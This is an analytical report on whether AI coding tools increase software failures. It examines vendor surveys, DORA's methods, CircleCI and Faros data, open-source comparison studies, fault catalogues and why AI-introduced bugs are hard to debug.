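Each sponsor tends to find the problem at the stage where its own product would help. Qodo sells code review and blames gaps in the checks before a merge. Lightrun, which sells data from inside running programs, reports that 44% of failures by AI reliability and monitoring tools happened because the tools hadn't captured such data. New Relic's results suggest that review isn't enough and that companies should watch their live systems. The leaders Undo surveyed reported wrong diagnoses, which Undo says its recordings prevent. They could all be right, since software can go wrong at every stage.

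Scientists trust a result more when independent researchers replicate it, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Companies that sell remedies for bad code are much more likely to make the same mistakes, because they have similar reasons to ask about failures and leave out successes. A company whose survey found few failures would also have little reason to publish the results.

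An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an independent survey has an 80% chance of reporting a rise in failures if failures rose, and a 20% chance if they didn't. Each such report multiplies the odds of a real rise by four, so four of them would turn even odds into 256 to 1. Now suppose a sponsored survey has a 95% chance of producing an alarming headline if failures rose, and an 85% chance if they didn't. Each such headline multiplies the odds by only about 1.12, so four of them would turn even odds into about 1.6 to 1.

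Some of the apparent agreement is also repetition, because different sources cite the same DORA survey finding that instability is rising. Lightrun cites it in support of its own findings, and GitKraken's *Your agents write more code. What happened to your DORA metrics?* (2026), an advertisement for a webinar on measuring what agents do, cites it too.

### How DORA measures failures

DORA has surveyed software teams since 2014 and has belonged to Google since 2018. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered its 2025 survey between 13 June and 21 July. Google sells AI models and coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in good news about AI. Bad news about reliability is therefore more convincing from DORA than from a company that sells debugging tools.

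DORA also avoids the vague phrase "linked to AI" by asking people how they use AI and how their releases go in separate parts of the questionnaire, then checking whether the answers are related. DORA's *Survey Questions* gives the exact wording. DORA's instability measure combines the change failure rate with the rework rate, which is the share of deployments in the last six months that were unplanned fixes for bugs affecting users. Respondents answer for the main application they work on, and the 2025 answers varied widely.

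| Percentage that respondents gave | For change failure rate | For rework rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 17% of respondents | 13% of respondents |
| 4–8% | 20% | 14% |
| 8–16% | 26% | 26% |
| 16–32% | 20% | 25% |
| More than 32% | 18% | 23% |

The middle respondent's change failure rate was therefore between 8% and 16%. A team with an 8% rate that releases once a week has an 89% chance of at least one bad release in six months. Qodo's figure for AI-related incidents is also 89%, so it doesn't require an unusually high failure rate.

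DORA's other main measure, throughput, combines answers about how often an organisation releases software, how long a finished change takes to reach production, and how long the team needs to restore service after a bad release. DORA counts recovery time as part of throughput, so its instability measure doesn't include how long failures last. Two teams that each break their service in one release out of ten can get the same instability score, even if one recovers in minutes and the other takes a week.

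All these figures are respondents' estimates, though DORA's respondents could answer "I don't know" to the questions about failures. DORA argues that precision isn't always necessary because teams generally know how their performance is changing. GitKraken's survey of 554 developers and engineering leaders gives some reason to doubt this, at least for productivity, since 84% said AI made them more productive but only 20% could measure it. GitKraken sells software that measures productivity, but its result fits with METR's finding that developers misjudged their own speed.

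DORA's measure of AI adoption combines how much a person relied on AI at work in the last three months, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. This score describes one person, whereas the failure rate describes an application that a whole team may maintain. A developer who avoids AI but has nine colleagues who use it constantly would count as a low adopter, even though AI wrote much of the application. Mismatches like this make a real connection between AI and failures look weaker than it is.

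The adoption score is harder to interpret because trust raises it. If two developers use AI equally often but only one trusts what it writes, that developer gets the higher score. The same developer may also check the code less carefully. Part of the connection between AI adoption and instability could therefore come from careless checking rather than the amount of AI use.

### From 2024 to 2025

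In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption came with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. Gene Kim, who worked on the original research behind DORA, called this "the DORA 2024 anomaly" and expected results to improve as people learned to use the tools.

Throughput improved in 2025. People with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput than similar people with lower adoption, but they still reported more instability. DORA attributes the improvement to developers, organisations and AI companies having had another year to adapt. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that it was "no surprise" for throughput to improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. DORA admits that it can't really explain from its survey why throughput improved and stability didn't.

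Comparisons between the two years need some caution because DORA designed a new measure of AI adoption for 2025 and surveys a new group of people each year instead of following the same teams. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that the annual report also changed its name from *The State of DevOps Report* to *The State of AI-assisted Software Development*, and calls this a change of scope. The new measure may explain some of the improvement in throughput, which appeared in the same year. The instability result is more reliable because it appeared both before and after the change in measure.

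The connection with instability is also fairly small. DORA gives its 2025 results in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers typically differ from the average. Its chart compares people whose AI adoption is one standard deviation apart, and the scale stops at 0.2. A difference of 0.2 would move a respondent only from the 50th percentile for instability to the 58th. Instability still has the second-strongest connection with AI adoption among the chart's ten outcomes, while throughput ranks seventh.

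Lightrun turned this into a claim that code instability is "up almost 10%" according to DORA. It probably misread a value of about 0.1 on the chart as 10%. The chart compares people who answered in the same summer, so it doesn't show that instability went up over time.

DORA's instability measure doesn't rise simply because a team releases more often, as a count of incidents would, but it can rise when each release contains more changes. If each change has a 1% chance of failing, a release with five changes fails about 4.9% of the time and one with ten fails about 9.6%. A team that used AI to go from five changes per release to ten would nearly double its failure rate, even if its code was no worse.

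Like New Relic's respondents, DORA's thought well of the code itself, with 59% saying AI had improved the quality of their code and only 10% saying it had made it worse. DORA also tested whether instability did less harm among people who used AI heavily, and found no sign that it did. It should have done less harm if, as defenders of AI often argue, failures matter less when a team can fix them quickly. Instability still went together with burnout and poorer products.

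The 2025 survey's results mainly describe people who used chatbots and autocomplete, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to agents. Among respondents, 61% had never used AI in agent mode, in which it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. Only 17% used that mode at least once a day.

### Correlation and cause

DORA's executive summary states that AI adoption "still increases delivery instability". In *DORA 2025*, a review of the year, Harvey (2025) likewise wrote that AI improves throughput "often at the cost of stability". DORA is more careful in a note in the full report, where it explains that it now speaks of comparisons instead of effects because it doesn't want to give "false assurances" that it understands the causes.

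Instability could instead lead teams to use more AI. A team whose software keeps breaking has more urgent bugs to fix, and its developers may turn to AI to keep up. They would report high AI use and high instability even if the AI was helping.

Another factor, such as deadline pressure, could also cause both heavy AI use and more failures. Suppose that half of all teams work under heavy deadline pressure and have a change failure rate of 12%, while the other half have a rate of 6%, and that AI doesn't affect either rate. If 80% of the pressured teams but only 40% of the others use AI heavily, the average failure rate would be 10% for heavy users and 7.5% for light users. A survey would then show a failure rate a third higher among heavy users, even though AI caused none of the difference.

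DORA tries to deal with this by comparing people with similar traits, working environments and processes. This helps only with differences it asks about. Its questions cover focused time, resources and whether a team's goals are stable, but none is directly about deadline pressure.

The correlation is still useful evidence. If AI had made releases much more reliable, heavy users should have reported fewer failures than similar light users, but they reported more in both 2024 and 2025. If AI was already making releases safer in those years, something hid the improvement. The survey can't show how many failures AI caused, or whether a particular team would have had fewer without it. It is "a snapshot, not a video", in DORA's words, and can't compare the same teams before and after they adopted AI, as Chen and Stratton's method does for firms.

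### No annual DORA survey in 2026

The podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) sums up DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment from AI as a warning that AI without good engineering "just scales your problems". The report describes a "J curve", in which productivity dips for the first one to three months after a company adopts AI and then climbs. Leaders surveyed during the dip would give a gloomier account than they would six months later. Few of Undo's respondents can have been at that stage, though, because most large companies had adopted AI coding tools well before the summer of 2026. The curve also tracks only productivity, so it doesn't show whether releases became more or less reliable.

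*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reported in September that DORA had dropped both its survey and its annual report for 2026. In late 2025, DORA (2025) was still suggesting things for readers to do while they waited for the 2026 survey. DORA now wants to do more interviews and observation, and to publish faster than a yearly survey allows. Jennifer Riggins, a technology journalist who wrote about the decision for LeadDev, agreed that an annual survey was too slow for AI. But in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), she doubted that anyone could replace such a thorough picture of the whole industry.

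Survey results about AI can go out of date quickly. InfoQ reports that in Atlassian's survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in one year. DORA's answers from mid-2025 may be just as out of date.

2026 is the first full year in which many developers have worked mainly through agents, but it has no DORA results to compare with those from 2025. Circei, whose company Waydev sells engineering analytics, thinks vendors, analysts and consultancies will have to provide the benchmarks instead, and advises readers to discount all vendors' claims, including Waydev's.

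## Does AI-generated code fail more often when failures are measured?

Build servers, code repositories and incident trackers record failures automatically, regardless of what engineers think of AI. These records suggest that total failures have gone up, largely because developers now make far more changes. The evidence is mixed on whether each change is riskier. In popular open-source projects, about 3.7% of AI agents' pull requests needed a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. But at a software company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the share of changes that developers undid did not rise.

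### Failures per change, total failures and severity

A company can have more incidents simply because it makes more changes, and the harm also depends on how serious each incident is. For example, a company that makes 1,000 changes a quarter, 2% of which cause an incident lasting 30 minutes on average, has 20 incidents totaling 10 hours.

| Situation | Changes | Share that cause an incident | Incidents | Average length | Total downtime |
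|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Twice as many changes | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Twice as many changes, faster repairs | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
| Twice as many changes, each half as risky | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Twice as many changes, each half as risky, slower repairs | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 90 minutes | 30 hours |

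In the second row, incidents double although the code is no worse. In the last row, each change is half as risky as before, but customers lose three times as many hours. That could happen if engineers took much longer to repair code they hadn't written.

GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026). Many commits never reach a live system, so the number of releases has probably grown much less. But a company whose changes did increase fivefold would have to cut its failure rate by 80% to keep the number of failures from rising.

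The reports about Amazon mostly describe the number of failures and their severity. The disputed outage at Amazon Web Services was a single event, so it doesn't show how risky changes by Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, are in general. The jump in AI-related outages at Amazon's retail business could have happened at a constant failure rate if agents were making many more changes. The company's stricter approval rule for junior engineers makes sense whether or not the failure rate rose, because even a rare outage is very expensive for a retailer of that size.

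### Builds that fail before release

CircleCI provides continuous integration for thousands of software teams, so its servers record whether each run of building and testing succeeds. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery*, published in early 2026, covers 28.7 million runs from 1 to 28 September 2025. On the main branch, the shared version of the code that teams release from, only 70.8% of runs succeeded. That was the lowest rate in more than five years and below the 90% that CircleCI recommends.

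The success rate has since improved. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) put it at 76.7%, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. CircleCI then analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reported that success rates had recovered from the five-year low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner.

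A failed run usually means the tests caught a problem before customers saw it. Suppose a team makes 100 faulty changes and its tests catch 90 of them, so 10 reach production. If agents double the faulty changes to 200 and the team improves its tests to catch 95%, builds will fail 190 times instead of 90, but the same number of faults will reach production. If the tests still catch only 90%, 20 faults will reach production. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a team has worse code or stricter tests.

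It also counts runs rather than changes, so one mistake can produce five failed runs if the fault stays on the main branch while four more changes arrive. Some tests fail at random, or because an outside service is down. CircleCI reports that the typical team took 72 minutes to get from a failed build to a working one in September 2025, 13% longer than a year before, but the live system may be working perfectly during that time.

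CircleCI blames AI for the fall in success rates, but its figures compare one year with another and don't separate AI-generated code from the rest. Agents were surely writing more code in August 2026 than in September 2025, so if their code were simply worse, the success rate should have kept falling, but it recovered. Teams were also running more checks per run by August, so they didn't improve their results by testing less. Better models, better tests or more careful developers could each explain the improvement.

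Most teams still weren't getting more changes onto the main branch. Between early 2026 and August, the number of workflows (sets of automated checks) active on a typical day rose 40% on feature branches, separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes. It rose only 17% on main branches, where the median workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day. This fits Undo's survey, in which 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

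Confident Commit suggests that teams are starting more work than they can finish. If a team finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress, the average change takes two weeks. If agents let the team work on 40 at once but it still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks. Developers would feel busier, and customers would wait longer for each change.

CircleCI cites its fastest teams as proof that companies can escape this problem. The top 5% ran 26% more main-branch workflows in September 2025 than a year earlier, while the median team ran 7% fewer. But Bowley notes in *More code, less delivery* that the top group's pipelines take six seconds on average, which is hardly enough time to build and test a large program. In CircleCI's industry ranking, civil engineering and utilities come first for throughput, which CircleCI attributes to their many small, predictable jobs, such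 as checking structured data. Some of the fastest teams may therefore be running automated data checks rather than releasing software. CircleCI also sells the automated validation that it recommends to other teams.

### The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request

In Faros AI's telemetry, incidents per pull request rose 242.7% as teams went from low to high AI use, the most alarming figure from real records. Faros AI presents its results as a counterpoint to DORA's survey, though articles sometimes mistakenly credit the figure to DORA.

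Faros AI studied more than 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest, using data from tools such as incident trackers and version control. It reported a metric only if at least six companies supplied data for it, so the incident figures may cover only a small part of the full sample.

The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request doesn't fit well with Faros AI's other results. Monthly incidents rose 57.9%, and each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. If the teams stayed the same size, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36). All three figures can describe the same teams only if the total number of pull requests fell by more than half.

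Averaging percentages could explain the gap. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 6, a rise of 500%, while another goes from 10 to 9, a fall of 10%. The average of the two changes is a rise of 245%. But if both teams merge 100 pull requests in each period, their combined incidents go from 11 to 15, a rise of only 36%. Teams that start with very few incidents can therefore have a large effect on the average. Different companies may also have supplied the data for different metrics.

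Faros AI sometimes confuses the incident rate with the total number of incidents. It writes that "incidents have tripled", but monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and only the number of incidents per pull request more than tripled.

Its results for bugs are more consistent. Bugs per developer rose 54% and pull requests rose 16.2%, which implies about 33% more bugs per pull request, close to the 28.7% that Faros AI reports. But the average pull request also grew by 51.3%, so there were roughly 15% fewer bugs per changed line (1.287 ÷ 1.513 = 0.85). The average pull request is still riskier to a reviewer because it is larger and contains more bugs. Faros AI says it plans to examine whether larger pull requests explain most of the decline in quality.

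Faros AI's 2025 report, on more than 10,000 developers, had quite different results. Bugs per developer were up only 9% and merged pull requests per developer were up 98%, which implies about 45% fewer bugs per pull request. Faros AI warns that the two reports cover different samples and don't form a precise trend. Such a large reversal in one year could be due as much to the change in companies sampled as to the AI tools.

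Faros AI also had no comparison group of teams that stayed at low AI use. AI use grew over the two years, so the high-use quarters mostly came later, and other changes over that time, such as layoffs or tighter deadlines, could have added to the incidents.

### Projects and companies that adopted AI

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) did use a comparison group. The team studied Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor settings file, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, and used the file's date as the adoption date. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted Cursor and compared how the two groups changed, using the same difference-in-differences method as Chen and Stratton.

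In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor made 55% more commits than they otherwise would have and added several times as many lines of code. After two months, these gains had disappeared. Warnings from static analysis tools, which check code for likely bugs and security holes without running it, rose by about 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 42%. Both remained higher over the six months the researchers tracked after adoption.

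The Cursor projects had more warnings mainly because they had more code. Once the researchers accounted for the growth of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, so the extra warnings don't show that it wrote worse code. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Some warnings are false alarms and others concern faults that no user will ever trigger, so counting warnings doesn't measure failures.

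Messier code probably wasn't the only reason the speed gain vanished. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They think many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects that kept adjusting their Cursor settings, which suggests they were still using it, kept some of the extra speed. Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, so much of the study describes tools that are now badly out of date.

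Hao He, who led the Cursor study, also led *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). This more recent study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end, the company was making 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

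The researchers found that reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, but their total number must have risen a lot. If the share fell by a tenth, the company would have had about 2.8 times as many reverts (3.1 × 0.9). This is a real case of total failures rising steeply while the failure rate stays flat or falls, at least for failures serious enough to undo.

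Other results from the same company are less reassuring. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The extra fixes could be for old bugs that developers finally had time to deal with, or for new ones that AI had introduced. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. But in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-authored pull request, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This link is coarse, according to He and colleagues, because they couldn't see which files each change touched.

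Reverts are also a weak measure of failure. An engineer with an agent may find it easier to write a quick fix than to undo a change that colleagues have already built on, so reverts could fall even if bugs were increasing. The researchers didn't measure production incidents, and conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new codebases. In its older codebases, output rose by only about 12% after developers adopted AI, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The companies Undo surveyed have complex codebases, many of them probably old, so they may get worse results from AI.

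### Agents' and people's changes in the same projects

Several researchers have compared code by agents and people within the same open-source projects, so that a badly run project doesn't make either group look worse. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed the same files within 30 days. They and an AI judge then checked whether each one corrected the original change. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, compared how often developers reverted commits. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, measured how long merged lines lasted before somebody changed them. They also summarise Xia and Miller's study of 182 projects.

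| Study | What it measures | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that needed a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% against 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Rate at which developers changed lines to correct defects | 49% higher |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits that developers reverted (Claude Code only) | 32% lower |
| Rahman and colleagues | Time until somebody changed a line for any reason | Longer for supervised agents, no clear difference for the autonomous agent Devin |

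Follow-up fixes are the closest of these measures to a failure rate. Within the same projects, an agent's pull request had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Across all the projects, the difference was about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests. Fixing a typo counts the same as fixing a bug that deletes customers' data, so the result doesn't show how serious the faults were or whether they reached a live system.

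Lighter review could explain some of the difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If reviewers would have caught many of these faults, agents' merged code may be worse than people's only because fewer people read it. Agents and people may also take on different tasks. All the pull requests in the comparison date from the first half of 2025, so the agents were much weaker than those of late 2026.

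Claude Code's low revert rate, like the revert data from He's company, can miss failures because developers can repair a change without undoing it. The census also found that agents' commits came just before a bug fix in the same file less often than their share of all commits would predict, and it cites this as evidence that agents don't add more defects. But it counted only bug fixes by people. In the comparison of pull requests, the same agent made about 70% of the verified fixes to its own code, while people made 89% of the fixes to people's code. If this pattern holds more widely, the census missed most of the fixes to agents' code and few of those to people's.

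How long code survives is even harder to interpret. A line may stay unchanged because it works, because nobody has found the bug yet, or because people are afraid to change it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) found that agents' code was not modified sooner than people's code in the same projects, but they warned that this doesn't show the code is sound.

Rahman and colleagues re-examined the same 854,139 lines using 88 combinations of reasonable ways to measure survival. When they counted each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 cross-project analyses showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than people's. But a single clean-up can change thousands of lines, so those changes aren't independent. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

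Xia and Miller's finding on corrective changes also depends on how researchers decide that a change fixes a defect. Many studies look for keywords such as "fix" in developers' descriptions of their changes. Rahman and colleagues tested keyword rules and AI models against 618 labels assigned by people. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Keyword rules scored 0.38, while AI models scored about 0.7, which is roughly how well two people agree with each other. When Rahman's team repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on its own data, the extra corrective changes depended on which method it used.

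The direct check of follow-up fixes is therefore the best evidence that agents' changes were somewhat riskier in 2025, but the growth in volume can matter just as much. A company that merges 1,000 pull requests a month would need about 23 fixes at the 2.34% rate for people's pull requests in that comparison. If agents multiplied the volume by 3.1, as at He's company, it would need about 73 fixes at the same rate, or 114 at the agents' rate of 3.68%. Volume alone would account for more than half of the 91 extra fixes.

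## Why is AI-generated code hard to debug?

Many faults in AI-generated code get through testing without an error message and show up later as a wrong result or a crash, often far from the line that caused them. An agent asked to explain the failure may identify the wrong part of the program as the cause, and the engineer checking its answer may never have learned why the code works as it does. Agents also fix many simple bugs without help, so the bugs left for people are harder on average.

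### The faults developers find

Bavota's team catalogued 87 types of fault in AI-generated code, grouped into eight categories. Of the 914 GitHub fixes that matched the team's search, only 230 corrected a problem that AI had introduced. Most of the others were false matches, such as fixes for bugs that an AI tool had found. The team also analysed 299 conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to apologise for a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI to write code.

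| Category | Share of faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | 39% | Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no reason |
| Code that won't build or run | About 25% | ChatGPT called a function that didn't exist, and made the same mistake again a few corrections later |
| Code that is hard to maintain | 12% | ChatGPT rebuilt a component that the project already had |
| Configuration | 6% | ChatGPT kept forgetting to register a library that the program needed |
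| Performance | 4% | A wrong setting made a tool scan the whole project instead of only its web pages |
| Testing | 4% | ChatGPT guessed what a function did when writing tests for it, although it had written the function itself |
| Documentation | 4% | Comments described an older version of the code |
| User interface | The rest | A page left out information or showed it twice |

Code that won't build is the easiest to debug, because the error message usually includes the line number. ChatGPT users had to paste these messages into the conversation, whereas a current agent runs the build itself and can correct most of these mistakes before anyone sees them. The fixes and conversations are also fairly old, and the fixes end in October 2025. Wrong behaviour therefore probably makes up a larger share of the faults agents leave today.

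In one such case, Copilot updated a script to use version 3.5.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It also changed the checksum, a long string of characters the script uses to confirm that it has downloaded the right file. The version number was correct, but Copilot had made up the checksum, so the script would have rejected the right file. A reviewer could hardly have spotted this by reading the code, since checksums look much alike. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees said AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to see by inspection.

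Only seven of the roughly 800 faults involved two operations interfering with each other, like the two visitors who press a "like" button at the same instant. Such faults may be more common than this count suggests, because the catalogue contains only faults that somebody noticed and blamed on AI, and a lost "like" is easy to miss. Fundamentally wrong approaches appeared 54 times in the conversations but only seven times in the fixes, probably because developers reject obviously wrong code before adding it to the project.

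DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, studied what happens when people build whole applications without reading the code. By November 2025 it had built more than 15 applications with five AI tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns: wrong layouts, inconsistent state, wrong business rules, database mistakes, failed calls to outside services, security holes, repeated code, poor awareness of the rest of the codebase, and suppressed errors. In a to-do list, for example, a user dragged one task below another and the application saved the wrong order. In another application, the agent looked up a record by an ID from a different system.

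Suppressed errors make all the other patterns harder to debug. DAPLab's journal application had a button to summarize the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key for the AI service, so every request failed, and the user got a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". Without an error message, an engineer might learn of the fault only when a user complained that the summary didn't match the entry. DAPLab contrasts these silent bugs with visible ones in traditional software. But people write silent bugs too, and the group didn't build the same applications by hand for comparison.

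### Why the tests pass

A test checks a case that somebody thought of. In a shopping application that DAPLab describes, customers were supposed to get 10% off orders over $40. The agent instead took 10% off each item that cost more than $40.

| Order | Correct total | Total with the agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One $50 item | $45 | $45 |
| One $30 item | $30 | $30 |
| A $50 item and a $30 item | $72 | $75 |
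| Two $30 items | $54 | $60 |

A programmer who tested one cheap item and one expensive item would find nothing wrong. If the agent also wrote the tests, it might have entered $75 as the correct total for the third order. Four of Bavota's interviewees said AI-generated tests missed things they should have covered.

The shop had stated its rule, but the old systems Williamson described contain undocumented assumptions. Nobody can write a test for those, and the agent won't find them in the request. Bavota's team identified the reason for a fault in 186 cases. In 70 of them, the developer's request was the reason, usually because it left out a requirement.

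Agents can add hidden assumptions of their own. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which every warning in a program had to go through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and the rest directly to the screen. The function currently sends its text to the screen too, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if a developer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning. The developer's change will look harmless, and the root cause will be in code that had worked for months.

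Maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, can catch some of what tests miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. About half of those that passed the automated tests weren't fit to merge. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

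Maintainers rejected some pull requests because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug, but rejected others only for poor style, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was likely to fail in production. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest agent dated from late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI has since stopped using. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI explained that the benchmark had flawed tests and that its contents had leaked into models' training data.

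The more recent *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks from open-source projects. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, worked on the tasks with more than 20 developers who maintain those projects. The requests are informal and leave the agent to infer some requirements. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the program, a thorough agent should check whether a similar part has the same bug. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions are scored on quality.

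When Cognition launched the benchmark in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A solution can meet every essential requirement and still lose points, so these scores are not the share of tasks solved. Cognition doesn't give a score for human developers, who might not do perfectly either. Its audits often found subtle gaps in the changes that the projects had merged, and its reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of tasks.

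### A crash far from its root cause

Some faults produce an error message that appears in a misleading place. A program stores its data at numbered addresses in memory and frees that memory for other uses when it no longer needs the data. If another part of the program has kept the old address and uses it later, it will read unrelated data. Programmers call this a use-after-free bug.

In *We Let AI Debug a GDB Crash*, Undo engineer Barisione describes a real example. The debugger GDB crashed when Barisione turned off logging, which copies GDB's output to a file, but the problem had begun earlier, when a script turned logging on.

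| Step | What GDB does | What is at the saved address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A script turns logging on and asks for the command's output as text, so GDB creates a temporary object and sends its output there | Nothing saved yet |
| 2 | The logging code saves the address of the current output, so that it can restore it later | The temporary object |
| 3 | The command finishes, and GDB destroys the temporary object and switches its output back to the screen | Memory that is free for other uses |
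| 4 | Other parts of GDB run and use the same memory | Unrelated data |
| 5 | The user turns logging off, and GDB restores the saved address and tries to print a message there | Unrelated data, so GDB crashes |

The crash report lists the function calls in progress at step 5. The calls from steps 1 to 3 had already finished, so they aren't on the list. The report shows that GDB crashed while printing a message, but not where the bad address came from.

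Reading the source code doesn't immediately help, because each step looks sensible on its own. The logging code should save the current output when it starts and restore it when it stops, and GDB should destroy a temporary object it no longer needs. GDB crashes only because the logging code saved the temporary object's address while that object was in use. A test that turned logging on and off in the usual way would pass.

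An engineer who suspects a use-after-free bug still has to work out which part of GDB kept the old address, and can easily get this wrong. Barisione gave two agents the source code and the exact commands that caused the crash, but told them not to run GDB. On the first attempt, both identified the right kind of bug and the right temporary object, but wrongly said that another piece of code that also redirects output had kept the object's address. An engineer who believed them would have changed code that worked, and GDB would still have crashed.

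To rule out the wrong explanation, the engineer needs to find out which code saved the address at step 2, for instance by adding messages to GDB and running it again. Undo sells recordings that contain this information, and Barisione wrote up the case to promote them. The order of events is still a good illustration, because it doesn't depend on how well any product works.

Some testing tools can report where a program freed the memory that it later misused. In GDB that would be step 3, where nothing was wrong. In *RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2026), two people judged 51 such places, including some where programs had freed memory or set it aside without filling it. One person considered only 8% of them to be the actual defect, and the other only 14%.

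Crashes often happen far from the code that needs fixing. *RootSink* is a collection of crashes in C and C++ software. In half of the 1,954 crashes that the researchers reproduced, the developers' fix didn't touch the file where the program crashed. Agents didn't create this difficulty, since nearly all of the fixes with a known date are from before 2025 and people must therefore have written most of the faulty code.

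### How agents reach a wrong diagnosis

Agents often misunderstand existing code even when they understand the request. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four openly available models on 100 programming tasks each. They split the models' written reasoning into 76,537 claims and had another model check each one against the code or the task description. At least 9.6% of the claims were false, or about 18 per task. The rate was 13.5% for claims about how the existing code behaved, compared with 5.5% for claims about what the task required.

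The researchers checked a sample of the false claims by hand. Only 11% referred to something that didn't exist, such as an invented function, or to the wrong object. More often, an agent named a real function but was wrong about what it did. So most of the hallucinations that 93% of Undo's respondents had seen may have been false statements about real code. These are harder to spot because the names in them are correct.

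In one task, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a program reject invalid settings for Redis, a database. It wrote a function to check the settings and relied on the program to call it at start-up. But the program called such functions only for the main sections of its settings, and the Redis settings were nested inside one of them. The check never ran, so the program kept accepting invalid Redis settings.

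Undo's chief executive, Greg Law, argues that agents have a context problem rather than an intelligence problem. This case only partly supports that view. The start-up code was in the repository, so the agent could have worked out the answer by reading it. But running the program once with an invalid setting would also have exposed the mistake. In another task, the model Qwen3.8 wrongly assumed that a software library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then ran a check and corrected itself.

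Most false claims do no harm, and 97% of the successful attempts contained at least one. But two thirds of the 188 incorrect patches traced back to a false claim. When Wang and colleagues told the agent the truth about such a claim, it fixed the related defect in 89% of cases, so the difficult part was evidently the diagnosis. However, only 11.5% of these corrections completed the whole task, partly because many patches had other defects.

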